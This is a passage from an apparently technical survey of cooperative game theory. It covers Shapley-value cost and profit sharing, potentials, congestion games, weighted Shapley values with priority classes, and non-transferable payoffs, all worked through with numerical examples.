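With Shapley shares, a single profitable move from any other grouping leads to {1,3} and {2}, a grouping that no player wants to leave. Equal division has an equilibrium at the same grouping, but the players may never reach it. If everyone starts in the first workshop, player 1 can move to the second and earn 6 alone. Player 2 then follows to earn 4 instead of 2, and player 3 follows to earn 3.67 instead of 2. All three are now in the second workshop and can repeat the same moves back to the first.

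*Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (2010) studies games of this kind, in which each player joins one of several parties and every party has its own profit function. It proves that Shapley shares give these games an exact potential. It also proves that with n players, the highest possible total profit is at most 2 − 1/n times the total profit in any equilibrium, provided that a newcomer to a party never adds more profit to a larger membership than to a smaller part of it.

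The proof adds up changes at different resources, so it needs potentials that match the size of each change in a player's payoff. Suppose a player gives up 3 at one resource to gain 5 at another. Functions that match only the direction of each change might fall by 10 at the first resource and rise by 1 at the second, so their sum would fall even though the player gained. A rule that ensures only an ordinal potential at each resource therefore doesn't guarantee one for a game with several resources.

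Step 4 requires payoffs to be additive, so it would fail for a player who cared only about the slowest link on a route. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe additive worths as a standard assumption in work on cost sharing. Step 1 requires the share at a resource to depend only on who is present there, so it would fail if the toll on one road depended on the traffic on another. The proof still works if a player has a cost that depends only on their own action, since we can treat it as the cost of a private resource. The worths can have any sign or shape. The permitted actions can be any sets of resources, so the proof doesn't need the matroid condition that proportional shares require.

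Additivity is less restrictive than it may seem, because every finite game is a resource game with one resource for each profile, as Meir points out. Matching pennies has four such resources, and each player picks the two whose profiles include the side that player shows. The players then share only the resource for the profile they actually play. That resource pays 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, while a resource with one user pays nothing. Every resource therefore has a worth of zero whoever uses it, so the Shapley shares would also be zero and neither player would have a reason to switch. Because these shares replace the original payoffs with others that have the same total, the theorem does not show that matching pennies itself has an equilibrium.

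### Rosenthal's potential

In a congestion game, k users of a resource each pay c(k), so its worth is −k c(k). This depends only on the number of users, which makes the users interchangeable, and their Shapley values are equal shares of −c(k). The rule is therefore already the Shapley value. One more user changes the HMC potential by that user's share, so with k users it is

−[c(1) + c(2) + ... + c(k)].

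The sum over all resources is, apart from the sign, the potential that Rosenthal found for these games.

The potential also explains why households abandoned the trunk line in the multicast example. The trunk costs 63, and the private lines cost 60, 30 and 20. With three users, the trunk contributes 63 + 31.50 + 21 to the potential, and each private line in use contributes its price.

| Households on the trunk | Rosenthal's potential, in costs | Total cost |
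|---|---|---|
| all three | 115.50 | 63 |
| first and second | 114.50 | 83 |
| first only | 113 | 113 |
| none | 110 | 110 |

As the third, second and first households switch in turn to their own lines, the potential falls by 1, then 1.50, then 3, which is the amount each household saves. Meanwhile, the total cost rises from 63 to 110.

### Translation into an ordinary congestion game

Monderer and Shapley proved that every game with an exact potential has the same payoffs as some congestion game, once we relabel the actions. Every resource game with Shapley shares has an exact potential, so it is equivalent to a congestion game in this sense, even if its players differ greatly. Meir shows how to build that congestion game directly from the dividends.

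If a resource r has the worths of the three-player example, Meir replaces it with seven new resources, one for each non-empty set T of players. A player who picked r now picks the resource of every set they belong to, so player 1 picks those of {1}, {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}. The resource of T pays nothing until it has |T| users, and then it pays them the dividend of T in equal shares. Only members of T can pick it, so it pays exactly when all of them picked r in the original game.

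When all three players are at r, player 1 gets 6 from the resource for {1}, −1 from the one for {1,2}, 0 from the one for {1,3} and 1 from the one for {1,2,3}. These add up to 6, which is player 1's Shapley value. The payoff per user at each new resource depends only on the number of users, as the definition of a congestion game requires. In Rosenthal's potential for the new game, the resource for T contributes dividend(T)/|T| when all the players in T are present. Adding these contributions gives the same dividend formula as for the HMC potential.

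The translation is of little use for computation, because the number of new resources roughly doubles with each additional player. With 20 players, one resource becomes 1,048,575.

Meir also applies the theorem to an earlier result by Meir, Tennenholtz, Bachrach and Key on congestion games with failures, in which a random set of players drops out after everyone has chosen. They found a weighted potential whose factors depend on each player's chance of surviving. Suppose two households choose a cable that costs 60, and the second fails to connect half the time. The first household expects to pay (60 + 30)/2 = 45. The second pays 30 if it connects and nothing otherwise, so it expects to pay 15. These are the Shapley shares of the expected costs, which are 60 for the first household alone, 30 for the second alone, and 60 for both.

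The same is true in general, because equal shares among any given set of survivors are Shapley values, and averaging over the possible sets preserves this. Games with failures therefore have an exact potential. The factors in the earlier result come only from measuring each player's cost on the condition that the player survives.

### The repair of weighted congestion games

Kollias and Roughgarden restore pure equilibria to weighted congestion games by splitting the total cost x c(x) of a road with load x according to the Shapley value instead of in proportion to users' weights. Users with larger weights still bear a larger share because they add more to the cost.

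Suppose two drivers of weights 1 and 2 share a road whose cost per unit of load is c(x) = x², so that the total cost is x³. The total is 1 with the light driver alone, 8 with the heavy driver alone, and 27 with both. The light driver's Shapley share is the average of 1 and 27 − 8, which is 10, and the heavy driver's is the average of 8 and 27 − 1, which is 17. Shares proportional to weight would be 9 and 18. Now let the drivers arrive one at a time, and add up the share each has on arrival. Shapley shares add up to 1 + 17 = 18 when the light driver comes first and to 8 + 10 = 18 when the heavy driver does. Proportional shares add up to 1 + 18 = 19 in the first order and to 8 + 9 = 17 in the second. Kollias and Roughgarden define their potential as this sum of Shapley shares, added over all the roads, and prove directly that the order makes no difference.

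Their result also accounts for the special position of affine costs. If c(x) = ax + b, the total cost is ax² + bx. Expanding the square gives each player a dividend of a w_i² + b w_i and each pair a dividend of 2a w_i w_j, while larger sets have dividends of zero. A player who pays their own dividend and half of every pair's dividend pays

a w_i² + b w_i + the sum over the other users j of a w_i w_j = w_i (ax + b),

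and this is the proportional share. For affine costs, the two rules are the same. The exponential costs that Harks and Klimm also found to be safe give a weighted potential, in which a different factor applies to each player.

Meir notes that Kollias and Roughgarden assumed more than they needed, because the costs of the roads need not be positive or increasing, and a player may have a different weight on every road. When users share a cable with a fixed price, the cost does not depend on their weights, so the ordinary Shapley value would charge them all equally. Kollias and Roughgarden instead use a Shapley value with unequal weights for this case.

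The guarantee reduces efficiency. Kollias and Roughgarden measure the loss with the price of anarchy, which is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. The table gives its largest possible value when costs are polynomials with non-negative coefficients. The figures for proportional shares cover only games that have a pure equilibrium.

| Degree of the polynomial | Shapley shares | Proportional shares | Ratio of the two |
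|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 101.6 | 47.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1,118 | 277 | 4.0 |

Kollias and Roughgarden call the additional inefficiency modest, which is fair for quadratic costs but less so for the fourth powers common in traffic models, where the bound is four times as high. But these are worst cases over all networks. *Computing Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Shapley Value Weighted Congestion Games* cites a proof by Gkatzelis and colleagues that Shapley shares have the lowest worst-case price of anarchy among all rules that guarantee a pure equilibrium in these games.

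### Computing approximate equilibria

Finding an exact equilibrium is intractable even with Shapley shares, so Feldotto and colleagues look for profiles in which no player can cut their cost by more than a given factor. Their algorithm sorts the players into bands by cost and works down from the highest-cost band. In each phase, players in the higher bands move only if this cuts their cost by roughly the target factor, while those in the next band also move for much smaller reductions. When nobody has such a move left, the algorithm permanently fixes the actions of the high-cost players and goes on to the next band.

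Later moves by others could disturb the players whose actions are already fixed. The small moves prevent this by bringing the potential of the game among the next band's players near its minimum. Those players' later moves can then change the potential only slightly, and a bound on the potential gives a bound on the disturbance. The number of moves grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Each share is an average over all orders of arrival, which are too many to list, so the algorithm estimates shares from a random sample. For polynomial costs of degree d, it achieves a factor of about (d/ln 2)^d, times a polynomial in d.

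The method also gives approximate equilibria under proportional shares, because these stay within a bounded factor of Shapley shares. Feldotto and colleagues prove that a player's proportional share is at least 2/(d + 1) times the Shapley share and at most (d + 3)/4 times. An exact equilibrium always exists under Shapley shares. If the same profile is played under proportional shares, no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of (d + 1)(d + 3)/8 by changing strategy alone. This factor is 1 for linear costs, where the two rules agree, and 1.875 for quadratic costs. So even weighted congestion games with no pure equilibrium have approximate equilibria within this factor, which up to degree four is smaller than the d + 1 of an earlier existence proof.

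*Computing Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games via Best-Responses* (2018) achieves a factor of the same order for proportional shares without random sampling. Its players make best replies in the original game. Feldotto and colleagues instead run their algorithm on the modified game with Shapley shares, and its running time grows with the number of permitted actions. This is a drawback in networks, because even a small network can have an enormous number of routes.

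### From game potentials back to Shapley values

Shapley shares give a resource game an exact potential. Ui (2000), in *A Shapley value representation of potential games*, proved a converse that applies to all finite games, including those in which nobody set out to share anything. A game has an exact potential if and only if there is a cooperative game v_a for each action profile a such that

- every player's payoff u_i(a) is that player's Shapley value in v_a;
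- the worth v_a(S) depends only on the actions of the members of S.

Without the second condition, every game would meet the theorem's requirements. We could let v_a(S) be the sum of the payoffs u_i(a) of the members of S, and each player's Shapley value would then be their payoff. Resource games with Shapley shares satisfy the second condition because v_a(S) is what the members of S would produce, over all the resources they have picked, if nobody else were present.

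The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the theorem for a game with no joint product. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0. Let a cooperator alone be worth 0 and a defector alone be worth 5, and let the two players together be worth the sum of their payoffs.

| Actions of players 1 and 2 | Worth of 1 alone | Worth of 2 alone | Worth of both | Shapley values | HMC potential |
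|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| defect, cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5, 0 | 5 |
| cooperate, defect | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0, 5 | 5 |
| both defect | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1, 1 | 6 |

The Shapley values are the payoffs of the game. The HMC potential rises by 2 when the first player defects and by 1 when the second does. Each rise equals the defector's gain, so the HMC potential is also the game potential. It peaks at mutual defection, the only equilibrium. The worths of single players are used only for the calculation, since nobody in the game acts alone. Adding the same number to all of them would leave every payoff unchanged.

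Matching pennies has no such representation. With two players, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between their worths alone. Player 1's payoff is 2 more than player 2's when the coins match and 2 less when they don't. So when player 1 switches from heads to tails, player 1's worth alone would have to fall by 4 if player 2 shows heads and rise by 4 if player 2 shows tails. This is impossible, because a player's worth alone may depend only on that player's own coin.

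Ui's proof uses what he calls an interaction potential, a collection of functions Y_T, one for each non-empty set T of players. Each Y_T depends only on the actions of the members of T, and player i's payoff is the sum of Y_T over all sets T that contain i. If such functions exist, their sum over all T is an exact potential, because a move by player i changes only the terms that make up i's payoff.

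Conversely, suppose a game with at least two players has an exact potential Φ. A move by player i changes u_i and Φ by the same amount, so the difference W_i = u_i − Φ depends only on the other players' actions. Let N be the set of all players. Define Y_N = Φ + Σ_j W_j and Y_{N∖{j}} = −W_j for each player j, and let every other Y_T be zero. For each player i, the Y_T with i in T then add up to Φ + W_i = u_i. Let v_a be the cooperative game in which each coalition T has dividend |T| Y_T(a). The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of T, so each member receives Y_T(a) from it, and player i's Shapley value is u_i(a). The HMC potential of v_a is the sum of all the Y_T(a), which is Φ(a).

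*Shapley Facility Location Games* (2017) studies a game in which these Shapley values arise without a sharing rule. Players compete for users by choosing where to place their facilities, and each user picks among the facilities with probabilities that depend on how attractive they are. For every choice of locations, each player's payoff is a Shapley value. The proof shows this for each user and then sums over users, much as the proof for resource games sums over resources.

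Sandholm points out that Ui's theorem gives no procedure for finding the functions Y_T or for deciding whether they exist, and he supplies one. For two players, he writes each player's payoffs as a matrix. He subtracts the row mean and the column mean from each entry, then adds the mean of the whole matrix. The game has an exact potential if and only if the two resulting matrices are identical. In matching pennies all these means are zero, so the matrices don't change. One is the negative of the other, so the game has no exact potential.

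Few games pass such a test. A game with three players and ten actions each has 3,000 payoffs, but the games of this size with an exact potential form a subspace of only 1,299 dimensions, by a formula that Sandholm takes from Monderer and Shapley. A game with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore has an exact potential with probability zero.

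## Unequal weights and priority classes

The Shapley value splits every dividend equally, even when the players differ in ways that the worths do not reflect. Suppose two players produce 1 together and nothing alone. Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, point out that one may have to work harder for the project to succeed, or may represent many people while the other represents few. Many unequal splits also have potentials, but only if the players' relative weights are the same at every resource.

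### Weighted Shapley values

Give each player i a positive weight w_i, and let w(T) be the total weight of the members of T. The weighted Shapley value splits each dividend in proportion to weight:

f(i,S) = the sum of [w_i / w(T)] dividend(T) over the subsets T of S that contain i.

Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value, and doubling all the weights changes nothing. With weights of 2, 1 and 1 in the three-player example, the shares in the full set are

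- 6 − 4/3 + 0 + 3/2 = 6.17 for player 1;
- 4 − 2/3 − 1 + 3/4 = 3.08 for player 2;
- 2 + 0 − 1 + 3/4 = 1.75 for player 3.

They add up to 11. The corresponding potential divides each dividend by the total weight of its set instead of by the number of members:

P_w(S) = the sum over non-empty T in S of dividend(T)/w(T).

By the same argument as for equal weights,

f(i,S) = w_i [P_w(S) − P_w(S without i)].

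Since the shares add up to v(S), there is again a recursion:

P_w(S) = [v(S) + the sum over i in S of w_i P_w(S without i)] / w(S).

| Players present | Worth | Weighted potentials of the sets with one player fewer | P_w |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 6 | 0 | 6/2 = 3 |
| {2} | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| {3} | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| {1,2} | 8 | 2 × 4 + 3 | 19/3 = 6.33 |
| {1,3} | 8 | 2 × 2 + 3 | 15/3 = 5 |
| {2,3} | 4 | 2 + 4 | 10/2 = 5 |
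| {1,2,3} | 11 | 2 × 5 + 5 + 6.33 | 32.33/4 = 8.08 |

Player 1's share in the full set is 2 × (8.08 − 5) = 6.17, as before. Here and below, a player's weight multiplies the change in the potential, as in Hart's formula. In Meir's formula, the weight multiplies the player's gain instead.

Myerson's condition changes in the same way, so player i's gain from j's presence, divided by w_i, must equal j's gain from i's presence, divided by w_j. When players 1 and 3 cooperate with player 2 present, player 1's share rises by 1.50 and player 3's by 0.75, in the ratio of their weights. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that this condition and budget balance together characterize the weighted Shapley value for the given weights.

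A larger weight isn't always an advantage, because it also increases the player's portion of any negative dividend. When only players 1 and 2 are present, doubling player 1's weight lowers player 1's share from 5 to 4.67, because player 1 now bears two thirds of the loss the two players cause each other.

Kalai and Samet also describe the weighted value by orders of arrival. We fill each order from last place to first, drawing from the players not yet placed with probability proportional to weight. Players with larger weights therefore tend to arrive later. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, player 1 arrives last half the time and then contributes 7. Player 1's average contribution over all orders is again 6.17.

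The theory leaves the choice of weights open. Kalai and Samet suggest basing them on bargaining ability, patience or past experience, and they justify weighting by size with a theorem. If each player is a group of people that contributes only when all its members take part, weighting the groups by size gives each group the sum of the ordinary Shapley values its members would receive as separate players. The core is the set of divisions from which no group of players would gain by breaking away. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, cites a proof by Monderer, Samet and Shapley that every division in the core is a weighted Shapley value for some weights, if weights of zero are allowed.

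### Weights in cost games

When players share a cable with a fixed price, a larger weight lowers a player's payment. Suppose two players share a cable that costs 60. Each player alone has a dividend of −60, and the pair has a dividend of +60 because sharing saves the price of one cable. With weights of 2 and 1, player 1 receives two thirds of the saving and pays 20, while player 2 pays 40. In the arrival interpretation, the first player to arrive pays for the cable, and the player with the larger weight usually arrives second.

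Kalai and Samet therefore define a second family of values, which they recommend for allocating costs. It reverses the orders of arrival, so that heavy players tend to come first. Each player is then first with a probability proportional to weight, so the users of a cable pay in proportion to their weights. But Chen and Roughgarden's three-player network has no pure equilibrium under this rule, so the second family does not guarantee that one exists.

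For two players the families coincide once we swap the weights. This explains why two-player networks of fixed-price cables always have a pure equilibrium under proportional shares: those shares are weighted Shapley values with the same swapped weights on every cable. With three players the match fails. Compare proportional shares for weights 1, 2 and 2 with weighted Shapley values for weights 2, 1 and 1:

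| Users of a cable costing 60 | Proportional shares, weights 1, 2, 2 | Weighted Shapley shares, weights 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} or {1,3} | 20, 40 | 20, 40 |
| {2,3} | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| {1,2,3} | 12, 24, 24 | 10, 25, 25 |

The rules agree for every pair but not for the full set. Kalai and Samet prove that for three or more players and positive weights, the two families share only the ordinary Shapley value.

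### The same weights at every resource

In a resource game, let every resource r use the weighted Shapley value with the same weights, and add up the potentials:

Φ(a) = the sum over all resources r of P_{w,r}(S_r(a)).

When player i switches actions, each share that i loses or gains is w_i times the change in the potential at that resource. Since w_i is the same at every resource, i's total payoff changes by Δu = w_i ΔΦ. The game therefore has a weighted potential, which implies that it has a pure equilibrium. If an action also gives player i a fixed payoff of c, we add c/w_i to the potential whenever i plays that action.

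This step fails when a player's weight differs between resources. Suppose player i has weight 2 at the resource i leaves and 1/2 at the one i joins. Then i's gain from moving is half of what i adds to the potential at the new resource minus twice what i added at the old one. This gain can be positive even when the sum of the two potentials falls.

*The proportional Shapley value and an application* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2016) proposes a rule that leads to this problem. The rule splits each set's dividend among its members in proportion to what each produces alone, and it applies when these stand-alone worths are all positive or all negative. In the three-player example, the weights are 6, 4 and 2, and the shares in the full set are 6.30, 2.87 and 1.83. As long as the worths stay fixed, the weights do too, and the rule has a potential. A participation game in which all players share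 a single worth function therefore has a pure equilibrium under this rule.

Béal and colleagues apply the rule to peasants who own different amounts of land. If s peasants work together, their output is their fraction of the total land L, multiplied by a number z(s) that depends only on how many they are. A peasant with land a_i then receives a_i z(s)/L. This is a_i times the change in

[z(1) + z(2) + ... + z(s)]/L,

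which closely resembles Rosenthal's potential. Suppose the peasants can choose among several crops, each with its own function z. The stand-alone worths still have the same ratios for every crop, namely those of the landholdings. The weights are therefore the same everywhere and a pure equilibrium exists. Béal and colleagues count it in the rule's favour that the weights adjust when one peasant buys land from another, whereas an ordinary weighted value would keep the old weights.

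A pure equilibrium may not exist, however, if the ratio of the players' stand-alone worths differs between resources. Suppose two players each choose between two workshops, X and Y. At X, player 1 would produce 2 alone, player 2 would produce 1 alone, and together they would produce 6. At Y, the corresponding amounts are 2, 4 and 3. The proportional Shapley value gives players 1 and 2 shares of 4 and 2 if both choose X, and 1 and 2 if both choose Y. Player 1 also receives an allowance of 1.50 for working at Y, and player 2 pays 1.50 to travel there.

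| Workshops of players 1 and 2 | Payoffs | A profitable move, with the new payoff |
|---|---|---|
| X, X | 4, 2 | player 2 goes to Y, 2.50 |
| X, Y | 2, 2.50 | player 1 goes to Y, 2.50 |
| Y, Y | 2.50, 0.50 | player 2 goes to X, 1 |
| Y, X | 3.50, 1 | player 1 goes to X, 4 |

The four moves form a cycle through all the profiles, so there is no pure equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 have weights 2 and 1 at X, but 2 and 4 at Y. Dividing all the weights at one workshop by the same number doesn't change any share, so we can set player 2's weight to 1 at both workshops. Player 1's weight is then 2 at X and 1/2 at Y, so no rescaling can give both players the same weights at X as at Y. With ordinary Shapley shares, no move in this game would change the mover's payoff, so every profile would be an equilibrium.

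### Priority classes

Kalai and Samet also wanted to allow weights of zero. A player with zero weight receives nothing from a dividend shared with players of positive weight, but if all the members of a set have zero weight, the proportions are undefined. Kalai and Samet solve this with a weight system, which consists of positive weights for all players and an ordered list of priority classes. The members of a set T who belong to the highest class represented in T share its dividend in proportion to their weights, and the others receive nothing. This rule is called the generalized weighted Shapley value. Class 1 has the highest priority here, as in Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, but Kalai and Samet number the classes in the opposite direction.

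If player 1 of the three-player example is in class 1, the others are in class 2, and the weights are equal, then player 1 takes the dividend of every set containing player 1, for a total of 6 − 2 + 0 + 3 = 7. Player 2 receives 4 − 1 = 3, and player 3 receives 2 − 1 = 1. In terms of arrivals, players 2 and 3, the lower class, always come first and share what they can produce by themselves, and player 1 arrives last and adds 7.

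Priority applies to losses too. If only players 1 and 2 are present, player 1 bears the whole loss of 2, and each player receives 4. A player of low priority may also contribute a great deal and receive nothing. Kalai and Samet show that this possibility separates rules with several priority classes from rules with only one. One of their axioms requires that no player's share be negative when adding players never lowers the worth. If we strengthen it to require positive shares whenever every player also makes a difference, only the rules with a single class remain.

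Pure equilibria still exist, and one can find them class by class. A player's payoff depends only on players in the same or lower classes, because any dividend that involves a higher class goes to that class. The lowest class therefore plays a game of its own, which has a weighted potential and hence a pure equilibrium. With those actions fixed, the next class plays a game that also has a weighted potential, and so on up to class 1. Nobody in a lower class gains by changing action afterwards, since the choices of higher classes don't affect their payoffs.

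This argument needs every player to belong to a definite class. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, in *Axiomatic characterizations of the family of Weighted priority values*, relax the requirement. They rank the players by a partial order, in which some pairs may be unranked, and share each dividend among the members of its set who have nobody above them in that set. Suppose that player 1 ranks above player 2, that player 3 is unranked against both, and that all weights are equal. Each player chooses left or right, and each pair has its own joint projects:

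- players 1 and 2 produce 4 if they choose the same side, and player 1 receives all of it;
- players 1 and 3 produce 4 if they choose the same side, and receive 2 each;
- players 2 and 3 produce 2 if they choose opposite sides, and receive 1 each.

Player 1 always wants to be on player 2's side, because that is worth 4 and being with player 3 is worth only 2. Player 3 wants to be on player 1's side, where it gets 2 rather than 1. In an equilibrium all three would therefore have to be on the same side, but player 2 would then gain 1 by switching, so this game has no pure equilibrium. With priority classes this conflict could not arise, because two players who are both in player 3's class are in the same class as each other.

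### A potential with several components

The class-by-class argument proves that an equilibrium exists, but not that players who keep making profitable moves will reach one. We need a potential to prove that. According to Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, Hart and Mas-Colell claimed that their result extends to priority classes but gave no proof. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues set out to supply one, using a potential with one component per class.

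Kalai and Samet prove that priority classes are a limit of positive weights, which suggests why several components are needed. With two classes, we multiply the weights in class 2 by a small number ε and let ε shrink to zero. Dividends of sets that lie wholly in class 2 then enter the potential multiplied by 1/ε, while all other dividends keep a fixed size. For very small ε, any change in the class 2 part outweighs every other change. In the limit, we must therefore use lexicographic order, comparing the class 2 part first and the rest only if there is a tie.

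For any set T, let top(T) be the members of T in the highest class represented there, and define

Q(S) = the sum over non-empty T in S of dividend(T)/w(top(T)).

If player i is in the highest class represented in S, taking i out removes exactly the dividends in which i has a share, so i receives w_i [Q(S) − Q(S without i)]. For a player in a lower class, the same formula works once we delete all the members of higher classes from S. The potential is therefore a list. Its first component is Q for the members of S in the lowest class, its second is Q for those in the lowest two classes, and its last is Q(S). This is the closed form of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, in different notation. They also give a recursion for each component:

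The component of the potential that counts the players in S equals the worth of S plus the sum, over all i in S, of w_i times the component without i, all divided by w(S).

The two formulas disagree in a two-player example. The players produce 1 together and nothing apart. Both have weight 1, but player 1 is in class 1 and player 2 is in class 2. The rule gives the whole payoff to player 1.

| Players present | Shares | Closed form | Recursion |
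|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | none | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| {1} | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| {2} | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| {1,2} | 1, 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1/2) |

When player 1 joins player 2, the closed form rises by 1, which is player 1's share, but the recursion rises by only 1/2. The recursion ignores priority inside each component, so it computes the potential of a weighted Shapley value with a single class, which here means an equal split. In the manuscript of their paper, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues end the proof by stating that the closed form satisfies the recursion. Gopalakrishnan's 2013 thesis, *Characterizing distribution rules for cost sharing games*, contains the same recursion and statement. The example shows that the statement is wrong once there is more than one class.

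A correct recursion follows from budget balance, applied to one class at a time. Let A be top(S). The members of A together receive all the dividends of sets that include any of them, which add up to v(S) − v(S without A). Setting this equal to the sum of their shares gives

Q(S) = [v(S) − v(S without A) + the sum over i in A of w_i Q(S without i)] / w(A),

with Q(empty set) = 0. With a single class, A is all of S, and the formula becomes the recursion for P_w. In the two-player example A contains only player 1, so Q({1,2}) = 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, in agreement with the closed form. In the three-player example, with player 1 alone in class 1 and equal weights, Q({2,3}) is 5 and Q({1,2,3}) is 11 − 4 + 5 = 12. The difference is player 1's share of 7.

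The list also does not always satisfy the definition of a generalized weighted potential. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues require the mover's gain to equal the mover's weight times the change in the first component that changes. When player 2 joins player 1, the closed form changes from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The first component that changes rises by 1, but player 2 gains nothing. Their proof correctly shows that player 2's gain is proportional to the change in the component for player 2's class, but it omits the case in which that component stays the same and a later one changes.

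No other function would satisfy the definition in this example either. Suppose that both players can join or stay out and that staying out pays 0. Player 1 gains nothing by joining alone, and player 2 gains nothing by joining, whether alone or with player 1. Under the definition, each of these moves must leave the potential unchanged, so it has the same value at all four profiles. But player 1 gains 1 by joining player 2, which requires the value to change. The same argument rules out an ordinal potential, although Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe their games as a subclass of games with ordinal potentials.

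A generalized ordinal potential still exists. To construct it, we add up the lists over all resources, component by component. When a player in class k makes a profitable move, the components for lower classes stay the same because they do not count this player. The component for class k rises by the gain divided by the player's weight. The components for higher classes may rise or fall, but they come later in the list, so the list rises in lexicographic order. Since a finite game has finitely many profiles, we can replace the lists by their ranks and obtain an ordinary numerical potential.

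The order of comparison matters even with two players. Suppose players 1 and 2 from the three-player example are in separate classes, each with a weight of 1, and player 2 has an outside payoff of 3. When player 1 is in, player 2 joins for a share of 4 and gains 1. The list goes from (0, 6) to (1, 5), because player 2 causes a loss of 2 that falls entirely on player 1. The last component falls even though player 2 gains, but the list rises in lexicographic order. Every sequence of profitable moves must therefore end at a pure equilibrium, as with a single class.

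## Payoffs that cannot be transferred, depend on outsiders or come from very many players

So far, each set of players has produced a single total payoff, which its members could divide in any way and which did not depend on anyone else. Economists have extended the HMC potential to cases where payoffs cannot be divided freely or depend on outsiders, and to populations too large for any one person to matter. Most of this work studies how to divide payoffs within a given group, so it does not settle whether a pure equilibrium exists when players choose for themselves.

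### Payoffs that cannot be transferred

Suppose players 1 and 2 together earn 12, which goes to player 1. Player 1 can send money to player 2, but fees take two thirds of it. Player 3 is a banker who can transfer money for free. No other set of players earns anything. A single number can't describe what players 1 and 2 can achieve, because player 1 gives up three units for each unit that player 2 receives.

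Hart instead describes each set S of players by a feasible set V(S), which contains every list of payoffs that the members of S can achieve. In the example, players 1 and 2 can achieve any non-negative payoffs with x_1 + 3x_2 ≤ 12, and all three players can achieve any with x_1 + x_2 + x_3 ≤ 12. With transferable payoffs, V(S) would contain all lists that add up to at most v(S). The efficient boundary of V(S) consists of the lists in V(S) that cannot be improved for every member at once.

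Fix a positive weight w_i for each player. The w-potential is a function P_w with P_w(empty set) = 0 such that, for every non-empty S, the shares

f(i,S) = w_i [P_w(S) − P_w(S without i)]

lie on the efficient boundary of V(S). This requirement replaces budget balance. Hart proves by induction that exactly one such function exists:

1. Suppose we know the potentials of all smaller sets. If P_w(S) were some number t, player i's share would be w_i t − w_i P_w(S without i).
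2. As t rises, all the shares rise together, in proportion to the weights. The list of shares moves along a straight line.
3. For very low t the list is feasible, because players can always throw payoffs away. For very high t it is not, because V(S) does not contain every list.
4. The line therefore crosses the efficient boundary once, and the value of t at the crossing is P_w(S).

With transferable payoffs, step 4 gives the recursion for the weighted Shapley value. With the banker and every weight set to 1, it gives the following potentials.

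| Players present | Shares if the potential is t | Boundary | Potential | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one player | t | t = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | t, t | t + 3t = 12 | 3 | 3, 3 |
| {1,3} or {2,3} | t, t | 2t = 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| {1,2,3} | t, t, t − 3 | 3t − 3 = 12 | 5 | 5, 5, 2 |

These shares are the w-egalitarian solution, which Shapley introduced in his 1953 thesis. The solution is built up from the smallest sets of players to the largest. The members of each set receive extra amounts proportional to their weights, as large as the feasible set allows. Players 1 and 2 first receive 3 each as a pair, and then all three players receive another 2 each.

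Hart's chapter contains no participation game, but the equilibrium argument carries over directly. Let those who join receive the w-egalitarian shares and let player i's outside payoff be c_i. Define

Φ(S) = P_w(S) − the sum of c_j/w_j over the members j of S.

When player i joins, i's payoff changes by w_i [P_w(S) − P_w(S without i)] − c_i, which is w_i times the change in Φ. The game therefore has a weighted potential, and so a pure equilibrium. The proof requires only that every player's share is a scaled difference of the same function, so it works whatever the shape of the feasible sets.

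The potentials of several resources also add up if the weights are the same at every resource and each player's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from the individual resources. The second condition is more restrictive here than with transferable payoffs. Payoffs are often non-transferable because an extra unit of money matters less to people who already have more. Someone who earns money at two resources then values the total less than the sum of what each amount would be worth alone. This problem does not arise if every player uses only one resource.

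### Weights found together with the solution

Fixed weights compare one person's payoff with another's. If we measure player 1's payoff in cents instead of euros and keep the weights, the solution changes. John Harsanyi's value, from 1963, avoids this by finding the weights and the solution together. Hart and Mas-Colell derived it from the potential in their 1989 paper. A list of payoffs x is a Harsanyi value if, for some positive weights w,

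- x is the w-egalitarian solution;
- x maximizes the sum of x_i/w_i over the feasible set.

Under the second condition, the weights depend on the rate at which players can trade payoffs at the solution. For players 1 and 2 on their own, the weights must be in the ratio 3 to 1, because player 1 gives up three units for player 2 to gain one. The Harsanyi value is then 6 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. When the banker takes part, players can transfer payoffs without loss, so all three weights must be equal and the payoffs are 5, 5 and 2.

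Hart's definition applies the weights found for the full group to all its subsets. A participation game that kept these weights would have a weighted potential. But suppose the participants calculate a Harsanyi value for their own set alone, and the outside payoffs are 5.5 for player 1, −1 for player 2 and 1 for player 3. Player 2 always takes part, because the payoff from participating is never negative.

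| Participants | Harsanyi payoffs | A profitable move |
|---|---|---|
| {2} | 0 | player 1 joins for 6 |
| {1,2} | 6, 2 | player 3 joins for 2 |
| {1,2,3} | 5, 5, 2 | player 1 leaves for 5.5 |
| {2,3} | 0, 0 | player 3 leaves for 1 |

The moves form a cycle, so this game has no pure equilibrium. When player 2 is present, player 1's payoff falls by 1 if the banker joins, and the banker's payoff rises by 2 if player 1 joins. Under common weights, both changes would be positive multiples of the same combination of potentials, so they would have the same sign. With equal weights throughout, player 1 would get only 3 from joining player 2, and player 2 taking part alone would be an equilibrium.

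Harsanyi values at several resources cause the same problem if the rates of exchange differ between resources, since the weights then differ too.

### Worths that depend on how outsiders group themselves

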